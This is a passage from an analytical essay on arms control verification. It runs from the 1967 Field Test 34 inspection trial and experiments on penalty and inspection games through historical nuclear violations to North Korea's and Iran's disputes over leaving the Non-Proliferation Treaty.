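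These rates depend on the mix of fakes. The organisers built four types and expected inspectors to expose one more type at each level after the first. One type, a practice bomb, had plutonium in the wrong place, which a Geiger counter could reveal. The best fake, a rebuilt training warhead from an anti-aircraft missile, was meant to pass even an X-ray. Inspectors with Geiger counters should therefore have caught a quarter of the fakes, but they caught 40 per cent. Some of these catches were probably lucky guesses, since the agency also blamed guesswork for some of the false accusations. X-rays missed 38 per cent of the fakes, and they would presumably have missed more if the host had used only the best design.

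Larger teams got 73 per cent of calls right on average, compared with 63 per cent for pairs, but the agency considered team size unimportant next to access.

After the trial, five teams of three specialists from the nuclear laboratories judged the same designs on paper. Across the four levels of access, they called 2 per cent of real weapons fake, compared with 9 per cent in the field, but caught 28 per cent of the fakes, compared with 40 per cent in the field. On these figures, the specialists' caution would raise the floor on the penalty from 3.2 to 3.8 times the gain and the ceiling from 11 to 50 times the surplus.

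The specialists also judged each weapon by two standards. When asked whether it *could be* real, given the evidence from open doors and Geiger counters, they caught 20 per cent of the fakes and accused no real weapons. When asked whether it *was* real, and allowed to use their own knowledge as well, they caught 25 per cent of the fakes and wrongly accused 4 per cent of the real weapons. An identification curve describes this trade-off, but the difference here was only one more correct accusation and one false one.

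### The cost of letting inspectors look

Greater access also reduces the membership surplus, S, because an honest host reveals more secrets. The counts in the table cover the whole process, including tours of the plants, and count some secrets more than once. Inspectors with the least access were exposed to 33 different secrets, and those with the most were exposed to 60.

The agency also asked weapons experts to score the information by its value to a foreign country. The average scores for the four levels of access were 9, 18, 27 and 97, while watching a complete disassembly would have scored 445. With that much access, the specialists identified every weapon correctly on paper, though some were only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would explode at full strength.

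X-rays therefore more than tripled the value of the information lost, while correct calls rose only from 75 to 80 per cent. They might still have been worth using. Without X-rays, a workable penalty exists as long as cheating is worth less than 5.6 times the membership surplus, and with them the limit rises to 11.4 times. X-rays would thus widen the range of temptations that a penalty could deter unless they reduced the host's surplus by about half. The experts' scores do not show whether the loss would be that large, because nobody knows how many points the surplus was worth.

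Geiger counters and open doors raised correct calls by 20 percentage points and revealed only seven more classified items, but the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, did not consider this a good trade. The Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) called the design information that even a portable Geiger counter revealed "extremely sensitive", especially for some thermonuclear weapons. The agency's experts, by contrast, had ranked the location of nuclear material as the least valuable kind of information, reasoning that other countries would already know roughly where it was. The two American bodies might therefore have chosen different levels of access for the same treaty.

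The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant would reduce the number of classified items revealed from 34 to one at the lowest level of access, and from 60 to five when inspectors used radiation instruments. If they used X-rays, 59 items would still be exposed. The host would use general-purpose tools, cover telltale features such as radar antennas, crush the non-nuclear parts and blend the uranium. The trial did not measure how well inspectors would recognise fakes in such a plant, and some of the precautions might also hide evidence of cheating.

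### Seven falsified tests in 187

For the American proposal, the laboratory work mattered more than the judgments about whether weapons were real. According to the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, it did not matter to the government whether real weapons were destroyed, as long as the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium went to peaceful uses. Inspectors therefore had to determine the amount and purity of the material they received, and in FT-34 they did this in the host's laboratories.

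The hosts cheated in 187 of 504 laboratory operations, and inspectors caught seven of those 187 cases, just under 4 per cent. Technicians substituted materials while inspectors watched, changed readings by remote control and altered the balances. Most detections resulted from faulty equipment or careless staff. In one case, a technician told a supervisor within the inspectors' hearing that someone had changed part of an instrument the night before.

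Expertise did not help. Three scientists from the Oak Ridge plant, each a specialist in one of the methods, repeated the uranium analysis. They took longer over each sample than the officers had but still missed all 12 falsified operations.

The agency nevertheless described 4 per cent as "a substantial risk for the evader". If the risk stayed constant, a host that falsified 18 operations would have an even chance of getting caught at least once. But the hosts corrected their mistakes as the trial went on, so a practised cheat would face a smaller risk. The report does not say how often inspectors wrongly suspected the 317 honest operations, so there is no value of q to go with p.

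Most of the uranium tricks exaggerated the amount of uranium-235 by about 2 per cent, and specialists thought a determined host could exaggerate it by 5 per cent. On a declared transfer of 60,000 kg, a 5 per cent exaggeration would hide a shortfall of nearly three tonnes, or more than 110 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure.

Weighing everything that went in and came out would not have revealed missing nuclear material. One team's records for a batch were out by 800 pounds (363 kg), which was about 3 per cent of the batch's weight but 93 per cent of the weight of all the nuclear material recovered from it. The agency recommended weighing nuclear material separately and letting inspectors analyse it in laboratories they controlled.

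### Using the 1967 figures today

The inspectors were American officers with experience of nuclear weapons, chemistry or both, who had taken a refresher course on American designs. Soviet inspectors would have known less about the weapons, and their hosts would have tried to protect secrets, which the American plants in the trial did not do. But Soviet specialists might have tried harder than the trial inspectors, whose mistakes had no consequences.

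Fakes were also far more common in the trial than anyone would expect under a treaty. About nine in ten accusations made with X-rays were correct. If only one weapon in 20 had been fake, four in ten would have been correct at the same error rates.

The small number of weapons also makes the error rates uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with 40 judgements of real weapons at each level of access. If so, the 5 per cent rate of false accusations with X-rays represents two mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to 17 per cent. The penalty ceiling could then be anywhere from six times the membership surplus to more than 100 times. The range would be wider still if the same inspectors tended to repeat their mistakes.

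Some of the mistakes came from the instruments of the time. Heat and humidity interfered with the gamma spectrometers early in the trial, shielding hid some of the nuclear material, and X-rays did not show the inner design of some thermonuclear weapons.

Physicists have since proposed ways of authenticating a warhead without learning its design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes two of them. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed firing neutrons at a warhead and recording only differences, so that the instrument never measures anything secret. In 2016 R. Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed scanning a warhead's shape and composition and scrambling the result physically, without relying on electronics or software that a host might have tampered with.

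Either method could in principle raise p without reducing S, and so avoid the trade-off in FT-34. But the 2014 results came from calculations, and the "excellent sensitivity" claimed for the 2016 method is not an error rate. To compare the methods with the 1967 figures, we would need to know how often each one accepts a fake warhead and rejects a real one when rival governments operate it.

### Stealing and inspecting for money

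FT-34 had no penalties, so it cannot show whether people comply when they expect one, but laboratory experiments can. In the simplest inspection games, a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this prediction with 196 people in Leipzig.

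Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors, and the others could steal from one another. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and an inspector for each. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and always revealed whether a theft had occurred, and the inspector received 10 points for uncovering one. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the light penalty and others with the heavy one.

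With these numbers, perfectly strategic players would inspect 83 per cent of the time under the light penalty and 20 per cent under the heavy one. They would steal half the time under both. In the experiment, the heavier penalty reduced inspections by less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. It cut the odds of stealing by about two thirds, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to about 26 per cent.

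When the penalty for stealing was heavy, inspectors kept inspecting more often than perfectly strategic players would, so stealing had a lower expected payoff than in equilibrium. When the penalty was light, they inspected less often than such players would, and people stole more than predicted. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people are imperfect strategists. Rauhut (2009), who evidently analyses the same experiment in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that participants learned slowly.

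A government with experienced analysts and years to study its rival may come closer to the equilibrium than volunteers did in 30 rounds. If so, a heavier penalty would deter less than it did in Leipzig. But an inspectorate that had to follow a fixed schedule would behave more like the volunteers, and the heavier penalty would keep its deterrent effect.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred violations in an experiment. Standard theory predicts this for their game and, more oddly, predicts that bonuses for compliance encourage violations. If the inspector has to pay the bonus, inspections that find compliance cost more, so the inspector visits less often and cheating becomes safer.

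The advantage of fines may depend on the rules. In another experiment, employers could reward or sanction workers whether or not they had inspected their work, and rewards worked better. Employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. Rewarding members of an arms control agreement would also raise the penalty ceiling, as Png's subsidy for taking part does.

### Which error does more damage?

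Inspections in Leipzig never accused an innocent person. In theory, wrongful penalties and missed violations weaken deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by letting people steal under different rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Both errors increased theft, but wrongful convictions increased it more. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the difference mainly to risk aversion.

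In a 2016 paper, *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran found that wrongful punishment and wrongful leniency reduced contributions to a shared fund equally. Participants chose how much to contribute, and an authority that sometimes made mistakes punished those who held back. When participants could choose which error to prevent, they tended to prevent wrongful punishment, but their preference was no stronger than their own earnings justified.

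Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) obtained a contrary result. They varied both the kind of punishment and the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. People stole least when the punishment was something other than a fine and the procedure leaned towards conviction. They attribute this to fines and lenient procedures expressing less moral condemnation. The formula for the floor doesn't include condemnation, unless we count it as part of the penalty.

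These experiments do not establish that wrongful penalties generally weaken compliance more than missed violations do. The first result may depend on how much the participants disliked risk, and the third on whether a conviction carried any stigma. Between states, a finding that many governments regard as political may carry little stigma. A severe procedure would then lose the advantage that Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest.

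The case for giving special weight to false accusations therefore rests mainly on the penalty ceiling. These experiments provide little evidence about the ceiling because they measure how people behave once they are taking part. To test it, experimenters would have to let honest players leave, then raise the penalty or the rate of false accusations until they left.

Economists have also studied punishment without a central authority, which is closer to the situation of states. Players contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In short games, the punishments tend to cost the group more than it gains from extra cooperation. Over 50 rounds, punishment can leave the group better off if everyone sees who contributed. But when the record sometimes wrongly showed a contributor as a free rider, groups earned less with ordinary punishment than with none. With more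 severe punishment, they earned only about as much as with none.

The floor and ceiling do not include this cost because they concern one party's choice to comply or to join. A penalty between them can still make the members poorer as a group if they spend more on punishing one another than they gain from better compliance.

The sums in these experiments were small. In Leipzig the inspectors finished with about 4.50 euros on average, plus 5 euros for turning up. People risking a few euros may act out of curiosity or a sense of fair play, which are less likely to determine whether a government hides a weapons programme. Players were also anonymous and met in new groups each round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular opponent. States know whom they are accusing and will have to deal with them again. A finding may therefore harm the accused more than the formal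 penalty alone would, and the other members may be less willing to issue one.

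## Violations missed and accusations that proved wrong

Under a real treaty, unlike in Field Test 34, nobody can count a violation until somebody discovers it, which can take decades. The historical record therefore contains only the violations that were discovered and the accusations that governments chose to make.

### Who found the hidden programmes

In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) counts eight countries whose breaches of nuclear safeguards led to special reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of governments that supervises the agency, or to the UN Security Council. The table lists them, along with the Soviet biological weapons programme and a later discovery in Iran.

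| Violation | Began | Came to light | Found by | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist | Defection |
| Iraq: uranium enrichment and bomb design | 1980s | 1991 | Inspectors with special UN powers | Defeat in war |
| Romania: 100 milligrams of plutonium | 1985 | 1992 | New Romanian government | Confession |
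| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | Before 1992 | 1992 | IAEA inspectors | Inspection |
| Iran: undeclared uranium and enrichment work | Late 1990s or earlier | 2002 | Exiled opposition group | Public announcement |
| Iran: nuclear material at four other sites | Early 2000s or earlier | From 2018 | Israeli agents, then the IAEA | Stolen documents, then inspection |
| Libya: enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 2003 | Western intelligence agencies | Intelligence, then confession |
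| South Korea: enrichment and plutonium experiments | 1979 | 2004 | South Korean government | Confession |
| Egypt: undeclared material and experiments | 1960s | 2004 | IAEA staff | Scientific publications |
| Syria: suspected reactor | By 2006 | 2007 | Israel | Intelligence |

North Korea was the only case in which ordinary inspections made the initial discovery. In 1992 inspectors analysed plutonium the country had declared and found that the date of its irradiation did not match the official account. Among the cases Roberts discusses in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, this is also the only one in which he credits the IAEA with detecting a violation. North Korea had taken more than six years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections, so many governments already expected inspectors to find something.

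IAEA staff noticed that Egyptian scientists had published work involving materials that their government had not declared. Some of the work was 40 years old. While preparing a fuller declaration under a new agreement with the IAEA, South Korea volunteered that it had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium, but it disclosed another experiment, from 1979 to 1981, only after the agency asked about it.

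Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, reminded the Board that safeguards were not designed to find such small amounts. Failing to detect them is weak evidence of whether inspectors would notice the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

Libya is a more serious case. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections there and in Iraq and South Africa, describes it in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. But when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after seeing the invasion of Iraq, the agencies were surprised to learn that it had received drawings and instructions for a bomb.

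Governments with good intelligence do not always pass it to inspectors promptly. Israel told the United States in 2006 that it suspected Syria was building a reactor, and bombed the site in September 2007. The United States did not inform the IAEA until April 2008. When inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. Syria said the site had been a military installation and blamed Israeli bombs for the uranium particles inspectors found there. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor".

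In Syria, inspectors did find unexpected uranium particles themselves, in samples from a declared research reactor in Damascus. Syria eventually attributed the particles to material it had not declared. Sampling at declared sites can therefore expose undeclared work nearby, even if it misses an undeclared reactor in the desert.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the exiled National Council of Resistance publicised Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors visited the enrichment plant at Natanz the following February. In January 2018 Israeli agents cut open safes in a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs from the country's nuclear archive, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Institute for Science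 and International Security, 2025) describes the IAEA's latest findings on undeclared material and activities at four Iranian sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so nobody inspected Soviet laboratories under it. Wasil and colleagues attribute the exposure of the Soviet programme to defectors. The case shows that a large state could violate a ban for years without outsiders being able to prove it, but it is not evidence of how well biological inspectors would perform.

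### Iraq before 1991

Iraq also hid its programme for years, even though the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear material, which included highly enriched uranium fuel for two research reactors. The press had speculated about secret work, but according to the IAEA no hard information was available, and national governments held what little other information existed.

Dillon, who later led the agency's team in Iraq, reports that by January 1991 Iraq had produced large amounts of uranium compounds and built plants to prepare them for enrichment. Some of the enrichment equipment was at Tuwaitha, the research centre that housed the inspected reactors. Inspectors could check the reactor fuel correctly and still miss the weapons programme, because their job was to verify what Iraq had declared.

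After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers. The first inspection team arrived in May 1991. David Kay, one of the inspectors, later recalled that the team had drafted a report saying it had seen "everything, and they, the Iraqis, have nothing". UN experts pressed for caveats. A second inspection then uncovered undeclared weapons work, and the agency never issued the first report separately.

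Iraq had stripped equipment from Tuwaitha and another site and refused inspectors access to its hiding places, according to a UN document reproduced by FAS. It revised its declaration in July after a confrontation at Falluja, but continued to deny the purpose of its bomb laboratory at Al Atheer. On the fourth inspection, one expert doubted that the site could have been a complete weapons laboratory, but his colleagues disagreed and turned out to be right.

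The IAEA learned more four years later, in August 1995, when Iraq invited it to receive information that Iraq said General Hussein Kamel had ordered officials to withhold. The agency learned that soon after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraq was already heading for war, so it had little reason to worry about what inspectors might report.

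### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

By the late 1990s inspectors believed the nuclear programme was gone. The IAEA (1997) reported that joint teams had carried out more than 40 inspections of sites with relevant capabilities and found no sign of prohibited equipment, materials or activities. As of December 1998 no key nuclear disarmament issues remained, according to agency findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

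Blix suggested informally in 1997 that the Security Council could declare the nuclear goals met. The United States resisted because it did not want to strengthen the case for lifting sanctions. Findlay points out that the sanctions would have stayed in place anyway because of unresolved questions about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The inspectors left in December 1998, before an American and British bombing campaign, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

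Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Kelley writes that Iraq now cooperated extensively and that the IAEA's experienced team thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. American officials still claimed that Iraq was trying to revive one, and cited a disputed report that it had sought uranium in Africa. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search then found no weapons of mass destruction. In September 2003, Dawn reported, Iraqi scientists working for the new authorities confirmed that the country had had no nuclear weapons programme for over a decade.

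Before the invasion of Iraq, neither the IAEA nor the UN inspectors responsible for other weapons had reported a "material breach" to the Security Council. A study of the inspectors' own findings would therefore count no false accusation, even though invasion is about the heaviest penalty one state can impose on another. For an honest party, the relevant false-accusation rate includes accusations by governments that overrule the inspectors.

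The Security Council counted false statements and failure to cooperate as breaches, as well as possession of weapons. A television interviewer asked Blix, by then head of the other inspectorate, how much obstruction would count. He said one flat tyre on a car escorting inspectors was an accident, but two or three on the same trip might be serious. Asked where he would draw the line, he answered, "Somewhere between one and two." The nuclear charge was false, but the charge of poor cooperation depended partly on this kind of judgement.

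Iraq's past deception made it harder for a clean inspection to reassure anyone. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a country has a secret programme and thinks inspectors would miss such a programme half the time. If they find nothing, the official should still be 82 per cent sure. Another official who began at 50 per cent should drop to 33 per cent. To bring the first official below 50 per cent, the inspectors would need to be able to find more than eight in nine hidden programmes, and their record before 1991 gave little reason to think they could.

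This calculation may be too favourable to the governments that invaded, because it is based on the assumptions that they were weighing the evidence and that their initial suspicion was reasonable. It also leaves out the harm a mistaken invasion would do. A government that is 82 per cent sure may have enough reason to demand more inspections but not to start a war.

### Disputed facts and disputed words

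US accusations against the Soviet Union in the 1980s are harder to judge. O'Neill compared a 1987 White House list of twelve Soviet violations or "likely" violations with replies from the Arms Control Association, a private group that supports arms control. He sorted the accusations by what the White House and the Association disagreed about. Several concern the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences.

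| What was in dispute | Accusations |
|---|---|
| Facts (6) | Whether new ABM systems were mobile; the yields of underground tests; whether Moscow had dismantled certain bombers; "yellow rain" in Cambodia; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; the cause of an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 |
| Treaty language (2) | Whether a new system broke the ban on "rapid" reloading of ABM launchers; whether encrypting missile-test data "impedes" verification |
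| Both (2) | Whether the SS-25 missile could carry too heavy a load; whether an anti-aircraft missile had ABM "potential" |
| Neither (2) | A radar at Krasnoyarsk, which both sides called a violation; the operation of air and missile defences at the same time, which depended on a secret understanding |

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for "yellow rain" attacks in South-East Asia, where refugees had described a yellow substance falling from the sky. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that samples of it were largely pollen and argued that they were the droppings of wild bees. O'Neill counts the charge as a factual dispute and gives no verdict. If Meselson was right about the samples, the physical evidence did not support the charge, though that would not prove that no attack happened.

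The suspicion about Sverdlovsk was correct. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the anthrax outbreak. The charge about underground tests was much weaker, since the American method overstated Soviet yields. A researcher could not have told from how fiercely people argued in 1987 which accusations would hold up.

Better instruments might have settled some of the factual disputes, but not the dispute over what "impedes" meant. It was already clear that the Soviets were encrypting data. A party that honestly reads such a word more loosely than its rivals will consider itself compliant and regard any penalty as a false accusation, while its rivals will consider the penalty correct. The two sides will then disagree about p and q even if they agree on every fact.

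Soviet accusations also included disputes over fact, such as whether the United States had supplied nuclear materials to Israel, and disputes over meaning, such as whether radars in Greenland and Britain went beyond permitted "modernization". The United States openly acknowledged converting more B-52 bombers to carry cruise missiles than an unratified 1979 agreement allowed.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained that the meaning of "non-compliance" was still uncertain more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model agreement. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, described Iran's conduct as "breaches" and avoided "non-compliance" because the United States wanted to use that term to send the case to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers saw no difference between the two terms. Iran argued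 that it had not yet been obliged to report the Natanz plant, because it had not accepted a newer rule requiring earlier notice.

The Board took more than two years to make a formal finding (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). The Board made none against South Korea, although the government admitted the experiments and Goldschmidt considered the breach clear. South Korea would therefore count as compliant in a tally of formal findings.

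### Why the cases cannot supply error rates

To calculate p from history, we would need to know how many violations nobody found. The table has ten entries, but we can't tell from it whether those were the only violations, in which case all of them eventually came to light, or whether there were 90 others, in which case only one in ten did.

South Africa built nuclear explosive devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993. Building them did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Africa had not yet joined, but the case gives an idea of how much a state can hide. International inspectors examined the programme only after South Africa had ended it and destroyed most of the records.

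The detection probability used to calculate the penalty floor should count only violations discovered soon enough for the penalty to matter. At least five of the ten violations began more than a decade before they were discovered. The prospect of discovery after 20 years does not deter a government that expects to have a weapon within five years.

To calculate q, we would need to know how often governments accuse and punish parties that comply. Governments often make or withhold accusations for political reasons. O'Neill thought that opponents of arms control had sometimes raised charges to try to weaken the treaties. ElBaradei suspected that Western states were reluctant to press Syria because they hoped to draw it away from Iran. Officials in Washington did not want South Korea, an ally, to be treated like Iran.

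Many accusations are never resolved. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007 and 2008. The government suggested that they had come in on contaminated transport containers, but Olli Heinonen, a former safeguards chief, wrote in 2010 that the question remained open. When the IAEA cannot confirm a state's account but has no credible evidence against it, it calls the account "not inconsistent" with its findings, as it did for parts of Libya's history.

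It is easier to prove that a state cheated than that it did not, because a defector or a new government can reveal a violation. We can be confident that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2003 because an occupying power searched the country. Few accused states are searched that thoroughly, so some false accusations probably remain unresolved. The known number of false accusations is therefore too low. Secrecy also makes the known number of violations too low, and nobody can say which undercount is larger.

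### Undeclared sites and prior suspicion

The cases are good evidence that calculations for declared material overstate detection across the whole regime. In the earlier example of 200 plutonium containers, inspectors who measured 50 had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. If only one violator in ten takes declared material and the rest build secret plants, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the overall detection rate is 13.5 per cent. With no false accusations, the average penalty floor then rises from 1.1 to 7.4 times the gain.

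If both routes offer the same gain, a violator that can use either will choose the secret plant, where deterrence would take a penalty of 20 times the gain. Measuring more containers would not change this. Inspections of declared material are still useful because they force a violator to build its own plants, which takes money and time and so reduces the gain. The 5 per cent chance of detection is an invented figure. The real chance would depend heavily on intelligence agencies, exiles and defectors, and no treaty can order them to produce results.

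Prior suspicion also affects who gets accused. Suppose the two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier examples, and a government accuses a state whenever it is more than half sure of guilt. Before the inspections, it puts the chance of cheating at 5 per cent for one state and 30 per cent for another. Both are innocent, and the same inspectors examine them.

| Initial suspicion | Chance of accusation if innocent (q) | Chance of accusation if guilty (p) | Penalty ceiling, as a multiple of the membership surplus |
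|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 32% | 149 |
| 30% | 7.7% | 72% | 13 |

The more suspected state is more than 11 times as likely to face a false accusation, because the government needs less evidence to be convinced that it cheated. If every accusation leads to a penalty, the largest penalty that state would accept as a condition of joining is correspondingly lower. An average across all members would hide this difference, since most are under little suspicion. A penalty that trusted members would see as a minor risk could therefore keep a distrusted state out of an agreement, even if that state intended to comply.

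## What happened to membership when violators were penalised

A penalty that keeps an honest but distrusted state out of an agreement might also drive out one that has already joined. Several governments have left agreements during a dispute about violations, but most of them had either broken the rules or accused someone else of breaking them.

### Referral and the right to leave

Arms control treaties rarely fix a penalty. They send a suspected breach to another body for discussion, and they let members withdraw.

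| Agreement | What the other parties can do about a breach | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA safeguards | The IAEA Board reports it to the UN Security Council and can suspend assistance and membership rights | 3 months |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Complain to the Security Council | 3 months |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Suspend rights, recommend joint measures, refer grave cases to the UN | 90 days |
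| Test ban, 1996 (not in force) | Much the same as for chemical weapons | 6 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Raise it in a joint commission | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | Raise it in a joint commission | 3 months |

A member may withdraw from any of these agreements if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The other members have no vote on whether its reasons are good enough.

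The size of the penalty, F, therefore depends on what other governments decide after a finding. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its sanctions, so the maximum penalty that can be enforced depends on whether the violator has an ally among them. A paper sceptical of arms control from the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect negotiations. Washington did call out violations in 1987, when the White House listed twelve by the Soviet Union, but acting on an accusation is harder, as the North Korean case illustrates.

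### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first declared its nuclear material in May 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that the declared plutonium and waste did not match the agency's analysis, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a procedure in the safeguards agreement for going beyond routine visits. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

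North Korea gave notice of withdrawal almost three weeks before the Board made its formal finding of non-compliance on 1 April. At the time, it faced an inspection but had not yet been penalised.

North Korea claimed to be the victim of a mistake. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), it said inspectors had admitted that the mismatch might be the agency's "calculation error", and that part of it arose because scientists had poured solution from an experiment into a waste tank in 1975. Inspectors could have checked this account at the waste sites, so North Korea's refusal to let them is evidence against it, although a state may also refuse an inspection to protect other secrets.

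The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, according to a history published by the United Nations. North Korea then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty, as an IAEA document records, and allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer establish the history of the fuel. The Board responded on 10 June by suspending all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea quit the IAEA.

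In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to get power reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its existing plants. North Korea also received heavy fuel oil. It was therefore receiving aid for the next eight years, even though the Board had found it in violation.

The arrangement collapsed after October 2002, when American officials said North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared its withdrawal from the treaty, effective 11 January 2003. The Security Council expressed "concern" in April 2003. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea reported a nuclear test. This was more than 13 years after the Board's first finding.

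The test does not settle the 1992 dispute, because North Korea could have extracted the plutonium for it later. But North Korea does not look like an honest state that left for fear of a wrongful penalty. It faced only a small penalty, and closer inspection was a much greater threat to a country that was hiding something.

### Iran stays, so far

Iran has suffered far heavier penalties and was still a member in late November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) summarises the early history. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not comply. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear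 programme.

In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Of these cases, this comes closest to punishing a complying party. Iran observed the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its response fits the formula for the penalty floor better than the formula for the ceiling, because a party that loses the benefits of a deal whether or not it complies has little left to lose by cheating.

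UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Washington and Tehran failed to agree on how to restore the deal. By then Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent, well above what power reactors normally need. The sanctions therefore penalised a party that had broken the deal, but Iran had broken it only after its main adversary, the United States, had left. In a note printed by IRIB News' *ایران* (2026), Iran denies that the old resolutions have any legal force.

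The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Israel must have planned the attack before the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused the bombing. That may make little difference to a state deciding whether membership is worthwhile.

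Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later admitted inspectors to undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026, after a second round of American and Israeli attacks that began in February, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Neither country used its veto to protect Iran in 2006. The enforcement cap had fallen, although the referral procedure was the same.

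In its note, Iran says it has not suspended its safeguards obligations but cannot carry them out normally under threat of attack. It also says the United States, as a member of the Board, will see what inspectors learn and might use it to choose targets. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that China and Russia joined Iran in demanding an end to such threats before full inspections resume. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle to access and that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA. Both complaints may be justified, but the argument about targeting does not show whether Iran is hiding uranium, because a government that feared attack would make it either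 way.

Leaving the treaty has become a common demand in Tehran. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, quotes an Iranian website as saying that many official bodies now find membership "useless". But a member of parliament's national security committee warned that withdrawal could suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and lead other countries to act against it. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 November that Iran was a member and upheld its commitments. Later that month the committee's chairman said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. The treaty requires three months' notice, so a decision then could not have taken effect before February 2027.

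If Iran does leave, observers will disagree about why. It did undeclared nuclear work in the past and now refuses inspectors access, so its exit would look like a violator's. But it has also been attacked while a member, which would make leaving attractive even to an honest government.

### How two missile treaties ended

The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, ended when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so the accusation relied on American intelligence. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also objecting that the treaty did not bind China.

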